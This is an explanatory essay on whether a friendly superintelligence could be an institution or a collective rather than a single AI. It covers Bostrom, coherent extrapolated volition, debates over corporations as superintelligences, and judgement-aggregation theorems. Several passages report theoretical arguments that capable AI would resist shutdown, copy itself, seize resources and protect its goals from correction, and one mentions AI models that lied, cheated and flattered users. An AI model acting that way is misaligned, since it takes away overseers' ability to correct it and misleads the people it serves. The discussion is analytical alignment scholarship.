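# Friendly superintelligence as an institution or collective, compared with a single friendly AI

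## What do "collective superintelligence" and "friendly" mean?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a field now mostly called AI alignment have tried to work out how people could get such a system to act for their good. In most of this research, the superintelligence is a single artificial agent with one set of goals, and the problem is how to choose and install those goals. A smaller body of work is about groups. A research community, a state or a million cooperating AI programs can do things that no single member could, and such a group might one day be the superintelligence. Its goals would then depend on how it is organised, meaning who decides, who checks the deciders, and how the members' judgements are combined. Most of the vocabulary for comparing the two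 tasks comes from two writers, who introduced it between 2001 and 2014.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a software emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom illustrates this difference in kind with chimpanzees and dolphins, which would still have limited language and long-term planning even with more time or more companions. A quality superintelligence would surpass people in intelligence roughly as people surpass these animals.

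Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The members must be intelligent agents themselves, so he does not count one emulated brain spread over a thousand processors as a collective.

Firms, work teams, academic communities and countries have collective intelligence in the ordinary sense. Collective superintelligence is much further off, because it has to outperform everything that exists in the early twenty-first century. Increasing the world population by half would not be enough, nor would a teaching method that taught children six hours of schoolwork in four. The threshold also depends on the date used for comparison. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended some 12,000 years ago, and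 Bostrom suggests that, by the standard of that time, humanity today could be seen as approaching superintelligence. Whether any present firm or state qualifies as a collective superintelligence is disputed.

To show what would qualify, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication and coordination technology and a million times today's population, about seven quadrillion people. He asks readers to ignore the fact that such a planet would implode. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once, along with far more people of slightly lesser talent. Its civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence, though every inhabitant is an ordinary human.

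MegaEarth's advantage comes partly from division of labour and partly from having more geniuses in its larger population, who presumably account for a good share of the imagined progress. A million copies of one AI program would lack the second advantage, because their abilities would not vary in this way. The example also assumes that present-day journals and networks would let seven quadrillion people use one another's work. In a note elsewhere in the book, Bostrom concedes that the full returns from a population explosion would require more than minimal coordination.

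MegaEarth is loosely integrated, with members who trade, publish and quarrel much as people do now. Better tools for communication and joint work would integrate it more tightly. Bostrom expects that process to end in a single unified intellect, at which point the collective may have become a quality superintelligence. He means unified in function, and leaves aside whether it would be conscious. The difference between a group and one agent is therefore a matter of degree, and a collective could become a single agent as it grew more capable. Digital minds could get much closer to that unity quite easily. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things. A "copy clan", Bostrom's term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid that, and its members could also share what they learned by swapping files.

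### Which problems yield to numbers

Collectives do best on problems that split into parts which people can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. Collectives do worst on problems whose parts all depend on each other and can't be checked separately. Bostrom's example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust could write alone and which an office building full of hack writers seems unlikely to equal. He suspects that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs are also like this. If so, a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that no number of unenhanced humans could.

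A collective that could not solve a problem directly could, in principle, first build something smarter, because a superintelligence of any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Bostrom calls this indirect reach and considers it equal for all three. This complicates the case for collectives, because a well-organised body of people might next build a single superhuman agent, and somebody would still have to design that agent's goals. Bostrom thought better networks and institutions might by themselves produce a weak superintelligence in the long run, but that they were more likely to help people develop some other kind.

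His examples of collectives were mostly human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats groups of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a rough illustration, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, an ASI would do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The specialists are limited to 2010 technology because a group with later tools might first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

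They describe several forms an AI collective could take. A fully automated corporation might become a group agent, with something like beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. A market of AI agents might allocate work through prices and auctions with nobody in charge. Or a central authority might direct the whole collective. Central control is hard in human organisations because people can pass only so much information to one another and so need layers of managers, whereas an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee.

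Unlike the other routes, this one does not require the individual systems to get any smarter. Suppose AI programs stall near the human level while computing power keeps growing. People could then run millions of instances within a few years, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. They think the main question is which tasks such a group could handle, which is close to Bostrom's earlier concern about problems that cannot be divided into parts. Human groups gain both from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. AI groups today often gain only from working in parallel, since their specialisation may amount to a different prompt for the same model, and nobody yet knows how far near-identical copies can match a diverse team. If they can, the process might reinforce itself. Specialisation would save resources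 that could be used to run more agents, and more agents would allow finer specialisation. All of this is forecast and analogy, and Genewein and colleagues describe emergence in multi-agent systems as poorly understood.

### Capability without good aims

None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to be good, or even sensible. Bostrom describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", and imagines an organisation that lacks it. Its very large staff of superbly coordinated knowledge workers can run most kinds of business, invent most kinds of technology and optimise most kinds of process. But it fails to take proper precautions against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or whole future, so it grows explosively for a short while and then collapses. If it were capable enough, it would still qualify as a collective superintelligence.

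That organisation fails through neglect. Bostrom (2012) had already made a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system could have all these skills and still devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long.

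Bostrom argues that even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational agent, a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. The reply seems right, but the thesis only concerns what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a real system will probably end up with.

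His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is more useful for prediction. Some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal. Another is preserving its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not work for the present ones. Omohundro (2008) had similarly argued that a robot designed without special precautions would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. On his account, nobody would have to program in these behaviours, because they result from pursuing goals at all.

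The tendency to protect goals is a particular problem for fixing mistakes later, because a system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to stop people from correcting them. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. He also notes that software agents able to copy themselves freely need not care much about any particular body or program, and that what survives may be the goal. A population of such agents could constantly replace its members and still defend its goals, much as some long-lived institutions already seem to do.

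### Friendly AI

The technical term "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing on AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. *What is Friendly AI? (2001)*, a short introduction, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humans and humanity. The definition covers systems far beyond human ability, so Yudkowsky concluded that a safeguard must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the AI improved.

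Friendliness in this sense refers to outward conduct. Yudkowsky did not mean the term to imply any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship, so it can also apply to groups. A friendly collective reliably acts for the good of people and continues to do so after large gains in capability. The term describes the group as a whole, because a group with decent members may still do harm, and good rules may direct the efforts of fairly selfish members to useful ends.

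In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should determine what is good for people by working out what they would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind extends this idea to all people and everything they want. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

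Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. It should also take less consensus to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular future. If the wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

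Bostrom finds this proposal attractive because it leaves room for moral growth, keeps a handful of programmers from imposing their values on everyone, and gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, each confident that better-informed people would agree with them. But someone must still decide whose wishes count, and whether to include the dead, animals or digital minds. A selfish group could gain by excluding others. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the possibility that human values do not converge, and reports that the proposal's inventor considered it obsolete almost immediately after publishing it.

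CEV is a plan for one machine to carry out a collective volition. In a June 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that setting such an AI in motion would mean carrying out an approximation of humankind's extrapolated collective volition, and he denied that this volition was something external for an independent AI to satisfy. Both CEV and institutions can therefore run into the problem of aggregation, which is how to combine many people's wishes or judgements into one. CEV would do this inside the machine, using a model of what people would want. In an institution, people do it themselves through votes, bargains and courts, based on what they want now and whatever they happen to know.

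## Are companies and states already superintelligences?

Some institutions that combine many people's judgements can do far more than any single person. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI safety have argued about whether these institutions are superintelligences. If they are, people already have some experience of living with superhuman agents whose goals nobody designed with much care, which might help predict how AI will turn out. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many early writers on friendly AI. A good deal of it is in comment threads, and few participants measured anything.

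### The argument from organisations

In *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), Phil Goetz wrote that building a completely artificial mind is hard, but an engineer could build a system that uses people as components, each doing part of a task. He asked whether such a system would be any less likely to develop goals that its members don't share. He told his readers that they probably belonged to one already, because corporations are systems of this kind. He thought corporations were rather poor designs, comparable to the AI of the 1970s, because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

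Sebastian Benthall made a similar point more formally in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. The usual worry is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will improve its own intelligence, become extremely powerful, and do great harm unless its goals are friendly. Benthall accepted this logic but thought it already applied to organisations, by which he meant any coordinated group of people together with its computers. Economists routinely model organisations as having preferences. They are also very good at reaching their goals, and they can buy more intelligence by hiring analysts, renting computers and funding AI research. If some organisations also have motives very unlike a human's, people should worry about them now.

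### Breadth of skill

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had already answered a version of this in conversation with Benthall. He reserved "superhuman intelligence" for an agent at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to reach their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. Some organisations are better than the median person at digging oil wells, but he didn't think any were better at everything. He also said that organisations consist of people, who are not especially rational and whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that we should judge an entity only on the skills its goals require, so it doesn't matter that an oil company can't compose music. He added that many organisations already own or rent warehouses full of computers.

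Benthall's first reply seems too generous. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had all the skills its goal required. But a commenter on Benthall's post pointed out that nobody considers it generally intelligent, because it couldn't apply its methods to anything except chess. Benthall then argued, more convincingly, that a company that suddenly needs an excellent flute player can hire one. An organisation can acquire almost any skill that some person has, which is a reasonable description of general intelligence.

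Hiring gives an organisation the combined range of its staff's skills, but this makes it better than the best individual only at some tasks. A company that hires a flautist gets flute playing at a human level. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a team of internet users from around the world, who voted on their moves.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects some psychology experiments that compared groups with individuals. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, and members often rejected one another's wrong suggestions. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 study of a game like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. AI Impacts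 describes its survey as incomplete, and results from small laboratory groups are weak evidence about a company with 100,000 employees. Still, the crossword result fits Bostrom's suspicion that groups do worse on work that doesn't divide into parts.

An unsigned comment below AI Impacts' article proposes a much stricter test, called instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't find any better way for it to reach its goals. A modern chess program has this property relative to almost any human player, who should assume that a strange-looking move by the program is a good one. People don't make the same assumption about companies' decisions. A company's share price often rises right after it fires a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The commenter concludes that corporations are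 not superintelligences.

A reply to the comment treats efficiency as relative. Perhaps no corporation is efficient compared with the smartest other institutions, such as markets, but people may still have tried, in some historical cases, to constrain an institution that later became efficient relative to them. That seems right. The efficiency test is stricter than Bostrom's definition, since a civilisation of seven quadrillion people would presumably make plenty of visible mistakes. But the test matters a great deal for safety, because outsiders who can see that a company is pursuing its own goals badly have some chance of predicting what it will do next, and so of stopping it.

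### Speed

Companies are weakest on speed. No number of people working together could write an operating system in one minute, to use an example from AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles. Engineers distinguish between throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, and latency, the time taken to finish one piece of work. More staff can raise throughput enormously. A tax office handles millions of returns a year, which no individual could do. But if five officials must consider a case one after another, it takes at least as long as those five need, however many colleagues they have.

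Communication between people is slow too. One commenter on Benthall's post estimated that speech and reading carry at most about 60 bits per second, compared with 10 million for the optic nerve. The comparison is crude, because the optic nerve carries raw sensory signals while a sentence is already heavily processed. Even so, the parts of one brain can exchange far more information than two colleagues can.

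Benthall replied that computers now do much of this work. The pharmacy chain CVS collects data whenever a customer swipes a loyalty card, then searches the data for patterns and uses them to stock shelves and set prices, which no individual could do. The commenter answered that such a system is only as good as its algorithms, and that once those approach human level, the company has AI. This weakens the analogy, because an organisation that uses machines to get past the limits of human brains isn't much evidence of what groups of people can do.

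The slowness of large companies probably helps explain why anyone can control them. Legislatures and courts take months or years to act, but they can sometimes keep up because a company also needs months to change course. A collective of AI programs could do as much work as a large company with much less delay, and regulators have no experience governing anything like that.

### Self-improvement

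In an intelligence explosion, which LessWrong writers often call "foom", a system improves its own ability to improve itself, and its capability rises very fast. The idea doesn't exclude groups, and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the word "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated ones. The usual reason for excluding companies is that they can't modify their employees' minds. A company can replace people and rearrange who reports to whom, but an AI with access to its own source code could in principle change everything about itself.

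Benthall thought companies improve themselves recursively. A software company may use an issue tracker, a program that organises work on bugs and new features, to manage changes to that same tracker. Another commenter gave the example of Eclipse, a programming tool that its developers use to write Eclipse itself. A commenter on Goetz's post argued that if a present-day corporation were placed in the 1950s with only 1950s technology, its modern methods would soon let it outmanoeuvre its competitors. The commenter concluded that corporations must have been improving, with each round of improvement taking perhaps ten years.

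Both sides agree that companies improve, but they disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next. A commenter on Benthall's post compared this to a chain reaction in uranium. Suppose each improvement makes possible further improvements worth k times as much. If k is 0.9, the gains shrink with every round and add up to ten times the first one. If k is 1.1, they grow with every round until something external stops them. The commenter thought k was much less than 1 for companies and could exceed 1 for an AI, but gave no measurements for either. Another commenter replied that the whole economy grows exponentially, by a few per cent a year. That growth also comes from extra workers and capital, so it doesn't establish the value of k.

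Muehlhauser referred Benthall to an earlier debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve very quickly. Benthall mostly sided with Hanson, who doubted it. Benthall also argued that an AI couldn't improve for long through better algorithms alone, because computer scientists have proved limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve many kinds of problem. If he is right, AI and companies are more alike than his critics supposed, because both would need ever more hardware to keep improving. But companies can also automate their own work one task at a time, so their improvement may not stay slow.

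### Returns to scale

Commenting on Benthall's post, the writer Gwern Branwen said that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns. He cited work by the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows. Cities, by contrast, become more productive per person as they grow.

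We can write this kind of relation as Y = cN^β, where Y is output, N is the number of people, and c and β are constants. When β is 1, doubling the number of people doubles the output. With a β of 0.9, chosen here only for illustration, doubling a company's staff raises output by about 87 per cent, so output per person falls. With a β of 1.1, doubling a city's population raises its output by about 114 per cent. West blames the difference on bureaucracy, whose costs nearly always outweigh the savings from size as a company grows. He also notes that the average corporation lasts only 40 to 50 years, whereas New Orleans survived Hurricane Katrina and Hiroshima survived a nuclear bomb.

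A simple model shows another reason why returns might diminish. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a company asks everyone for one idea and uses the best. With ten people, the best idea will average about 123. A hundred people raise this to about 138, and a thousand to about 149, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The model is optimistic, because people with the same training tend to have similar ideas, and because somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in a game where a commentator at first took one of the program's moves for a mistake. If someone in a company of Go players had suggested that move, the managers would probably have rejected it.

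This supports Muehlhauser's doubts, but the scaling data are a limited measure of power. Benthall pointed out that a company with low profit per employee can still have enormous total profits, which matter more to its shareholders and to anyone in its way. Cities may also scale less well than they appear to, because they depend on food and roads from outside. One commenter guessed that counting these would show diminishing returns. Branwen himself warned against reading too much into the pattern, since humanity seems to have had diminishing returns for centuries, including the ones in which it achieved most. The data also cover companies but not states. Another commenter remarked that even a mediocre state can last for centuries, which no leading corporation does, but nobody in the thread had comparable figures for how states' abilities grow with their size.

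AI collectives might scale better. One commenter described a database spread over many machines. With n machines, total communication grows in proportion to n log n, so communication per machine grows only with log n, and going from a thousand machines to a billion would triple it. On that basis, a well-designed system could cover much of the planet before communication became a serious problem. But the calculation depends on the work splitting into chunks that machines can process independently, and others in the thread doubted that most problems can be split this way.

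On these four points, companies and states are clearly collective intelligences, and their throughput far exceeds any individual's. It is much harder to argue that they meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, because such a system would have to outperform current systems, which include large organisations.

### How friendly are existing institutions?

An organisation can have bad goals without being superintelligent. Goetz noticed that corporations seem to want many of the things that people want, such as loyalty, alliances, status and power, but doubted that they get these values from their employees. Suppose Joe works for Apple, wants more money for himself, and would rather give money to Amnesty International than to his employer. If Joe were imposing his values on Apple, the company would pay him more and give generously to Amnesty. Instead, Apple tries to make money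 for itself, just as Joe wants money for himself. Goetz took this as a sign that intelligent agents in a competitive environment develop similar values whatever their components are.

Commenters offered other explanations. Executive pay at American companies looks very much like Joe directing money to Joe. Apple's profits belong to its shareholders, so a company that seeks profit is doing what its owners set it up to do. This second objection seems strong because it explains Apple's behaviour without assuming that Apple has values of its own. Others questioned the similarity between companies and people. Companies seldom give one another money without expecting something back, and they merge, which people can't do and might not want to. The values that companies and people do share are mostly instrumental, like resources and power, and Bostrom's convergence thesis predicts these in almost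 any capable agent, friendly or not.

Yudkowsky criticized the comparison in the comments on Goetz's post. He said he found it amusing that people with certain politics call corporations superintelligences but never think to say this of governments and religions. He also thought they were diverting effort from a neglected global risk to a political struggle that already had millions of people on each side. Another commenter asked whether "unfriendly AI" still meant anything if it could cover ancient Egypt, which filled a desert with expensive tombs. Goetz admitted that he had used the term more for its emotional impact than because he thought it was accurate.

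Organisations have done terrible things. One commenter on Benthall's post estimated that unfriendly organisations had killed tens of millions of people, and many more on a generous count. The same commenter thought that humanity had been winning the battle against them for several hundred years, because many other people and organisations study the harmful ones and fight them. If so, our safety has depended on other organisations being strong enough to resist them. An organisation far more capable than all its rivals would not face that resistance, so the historical record is only weak evidence about how it would behave.

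### Should researchers practise on institutions first?

Ilya Shpitser, another commenter on Benthall's post, suggested that anyone worried about making a rapidly self-improving AI friendly should first try to do the same for something slower, such as Microsoft, the United Nations or North Korea. He thought this would be easier because institutions don't improve explosively, which gives researchers more time, and because they already exist, so researchers can test theories on them. People can also still understand institutions' goals and methods, even though institutions are in some ways smarter than any person. Shpitser concluded that if we can't make these institutions friendly, we have no hope of doing so with a rapidly self-improving AI.

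Muehlhauser disagreed. He thought it would probably take a superintelligence to work out what friendliness requires, which is why coherent extrapolated volition gives that job to the AI. He accepted that people could make some progress beforehand, but not by making a corporation friendly to test their theories. Shpitser traced the disagreement to their different expectations about AI. He was willing to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would resemble a messy community of competing agents, in which case it would be directly useful to know how to arrange stupid or corrupt agents so that the group is neither. His view looks stronger now that Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AI agents as one of the main routes to superintelligence.

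Other commenters thought that institutions might be the harder problem. They argued that an AI's parts do exactly what its programmers tell them, whereas employees forget instructions, lie to one another and embezzle company funds. That contrast is now weaker, since by 2025 a commenter on LessWrong could list AI models that lied, cheated and flattered their users. But the objection exposes a gap in Shpitser's argument. A failure to make Microsoft friendly would only be a bad sign for friendly AI if institutions were easier to make friendly in every way that matters, and people bring difficulties of their own, such as minds that nobody can edit.

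In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas (2025) proposed using AI to make civilisation much better at reasoning and coordination, perhaps as an even higher priority than technical alignment. He warned that people might then have to solve a "civilizational alignment problem", which could be hard in some of the same ways as aligning AI. He noted that people are still imperfect at making institutions corrigible, meaning open to correction.

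A commenter who had at first misread Douglas as saying that institutions are less corrigible than AI replied that we should compare the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with a future AI that has the same abilities and powers, not with a present-day chatbot. People can give the Federal Reserve a goal like maximum employment and stable prices, and it will basically pursue that goal within legal and ethical bounds. It makes mistakes, but none on the scale of destroying the sun. The commenter thought that if someone built an AI that replaced the Federal Reserve and was just as easy to correct, people would say the alignment problem had been solved.

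This is a good argument against dismissing institutions as a model, because the best of them meet a standard that nobody knows how to guarantee in an equally powerful AI. The commenter still thought institutions might be harder to align. Researchers can run tests on copies of an AI, which they can't do with a central bank. They can also examine an AI's internal workings more easily than the brains of a bank's staff, and can use training to adjust its behaviour in small steps. The most powerful institutions also already exist, so reformers would have to change incumbents.

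It is also unclear why the Federal Reserve behaves as well as it does. It could be because its staff have ordinary human scruples, because it acts slowly, or because Congress can rewrite its mandate. AI Impacts asks whether controlling a group requires limiting its intelligence, or whether some methods of control work equally well as the group gets smarter. Nobody has answered that question. If the bank behaves well mainly because of its staff, it might stop doing so if AI replaced them.

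Douglas answered that aligning an AI to run the Federal Reserve would only partly avoid the problem of aligning institutions, because somebody would still have to decide what to align the AI to. Aligning it to another institution would raise the same problem again, and aligning it to some combination of everyone's preferences would require somebody to work out how to combine them.

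## Can a group have coherent goals of its own?

Combining everyone's preferences may not produce a preference at all. A collective can be friendly only if it has goals that can be good or bad, and many groups have none. Each traveller in a crowded railway station wants to catch a train, but no common aim explains what the crowd does. The railway company does seem to have aims, and it keeps most of them when its staff change.

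List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above the people in them. In their account, a group agent has representations of the world, which work like beliefs, and motivations, which work like desires, and it can process both and act on them. A railway company, for example, has passenger forecasts, a punctuality target, and managers who change the timetable when trains run late. Its members need not share these beliefs and goals, so a driver who thinks the target is silly can still help to meet it. The account defines representations and motivations by what they do rather than what they are made of, so it could apply to a group of AI programs as well as to a group of people.

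An agent's beliefs and goals also have to fit together reasonably well. If a company officially believes both that it can afford new trains and that it can't, nobody can predict from its views whether it will buy them. Groups can end up with contradictory views like these even when each member's own views are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three members vote on two claims, P and Q, and also on whether both are true.

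| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority denies that both are true, even though no member has made a logical mistake. This happens because different majorities support P and Q. In this three-member group, members 1 and 3 accept P, members 2 and 3 accept Q, and only member 3 accepts both.

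List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. P might be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it", and the law makes the defendant liable only if both are true. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on P and Q separately and draw the conclusion from those results. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) mentions versions of the problem from as early as 1922.

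The gap can be wider than in the table. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims. Every claim therefore gets two votes out of three, while all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

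The votes can also take place on different days. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must vote in September on whether to cut other spending. Its earlier decisions are relevant to the new one, whether or not the same members made up the majority each time. Any group that pursues a purpose over many years will repeatedly face this problem.

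A group can also contradict itself when its members give numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no votes. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its total output. Each expert's estimate of the total is the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, because they imply a total of €3,090 billion while the average estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion.

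### The 2002 theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". It assumes that each member is rational, meaning that their judgments are complete (they accept either a proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both), and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept).

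We would like the group's judgements to have these three properties too. We might also want the voting procedure to meet three conditions. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of rational views the members could hold. Anonymity requires the result not to depend on which member holds which views, so everyone counts equally. Systematicity requires the group's judgement on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no procedure can meet all three conditions and always give complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

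For three members, the table above is enough to prove this. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. When members split two to one over a proposition, the group has to accept either the proposition or its negation, so it must always side with the majority or always side with the minority. In the table, P has two supporters, Q has two, and "P and Q" has one. If the group sides with the majority, it accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q". If it sides with the minority (a peculiar rule, but the conditions permit it), it accepts "P and Q" but rejects P. Both outcomes are incoherent. The same argument works for any larger odd number of members, using the narrowest possible majorities. In a group with an even number, "P and Q" and its negation might each have the support of half the members, so the group would have to accept both or neither.

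### Ways out

Each way out gives up at least one of the theorem's conditions. A common one is to vote on the premises and deduce the rest, which gives up systematicity because the group doesn't count votes on the conclusion. The group then has consistent views and can give reasons for them, which outsiders can check and challenge. But it may do things that most or even all of its members oppose, as in the company with the safety device.

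The result also depends on which propositions the group treats as premises. If the group in the table starts from the votes on P and on "P and Q", it must conclude that Q is false, although a majority accepts Q. A member who cares mainly about the conclusion also has a reason to lie. If member 1 wants the defendant to win, she can vote against P as well as Q, so that P fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins. Dietrich and List treat such strategic voting as a separate problem that affects many methods of aggregation.

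A group can also give up anonymity. If one member decides everything, the group is as consistent as that member. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) credits List and Pettit with a related result about rules under which the group accepts "P and Q" exactly when it accepts P and accepts Q. These rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts whatever every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. This is a serious drawback for a collective that is supposed to be friendly, because its goals will be good only if the subgroup's goals are good. That returns us to the problem of designing or choosing a good individual agent.

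A group that gives up completeness sometimes has no view. If it accepts a proposition only when every member does, it will never contradict itself, but in the table it reaches no view on P, Q or their combination. A threshold above two thirds is less demanding and still prevents the contradiction between P, Q and "not both". If the group accepted all three, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept them all, which no consistent member does. The group could still accept P and Q separately while leaving "P and Q" undecided, and a group that is often undecided will be slow to act in an emergency. In a related setting, where members judge whether to accept an argument, *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) proves an impossibility that holds even when the group may leave an argument undecided.

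*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) drops the universal domain condition. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side and all those who reject it stand on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the majority's views are consistent too. The members in the table can't be lined up this way. Member 3 has to stand in the middle to keep the supporters of P together and the supporters of Q together, but only Member 3 accepts "P and Q", so its opponents are on both sides. Discussion might bring people's views into such an order, but no constitution can guarantee it.

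Dietrich and List also describe rules under which a group adopts the consistent set of views closest to its members' own. If we measure distance by counting disagreements, each of the three members' sets in the table has a total distance of 4, and rejecting everything has a total of 5. The three sets tie, so the group needs another way to decide, such as leaving it to a chair or tossing a coin. Groups can therefore avoid incoherence, and working institutions do so all the time. But whoever chooses the method has some influence over what the group believes and does.

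### From judgements to goals

Goals involve preferences as well as judgements, and Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about preferences in 1951. Suppose at least two people rank at least three options, and a procedure turns their rankings into a group ranking. It should give a full ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the members submit. If everyone prefers x to y, the group should too. And the group's ranking of x and y should depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that the only procedures with all these properties are dictatorships, in which the group shares every strict preference of one particular person. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. If three members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. List and Pettit's theorem does not imply Arrow's, but Dietrich and List later recovered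 Arrow's theorem from a more general theory of judgements, as Mongin explains in *Judgment Aggregation* (2017).

John Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955, is much more encouraging. It is about expected-utility maximisers, agents who give each outcome a number (its utility), weight the numbers by probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose that every member is such an agent, that the group is one too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent as well. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With two members, and leaving out a constant that never affects a choice, this is

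U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

The weights are positive if the group also sides with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. Outcome A is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, B is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Bob, and C is worth 5 to each. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each on average, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for C is exactly halfway between its utilities for A and B. The group can't rate C higher for being fairer, and some philosophers consider this a reason to reject the theorem's assumptions.

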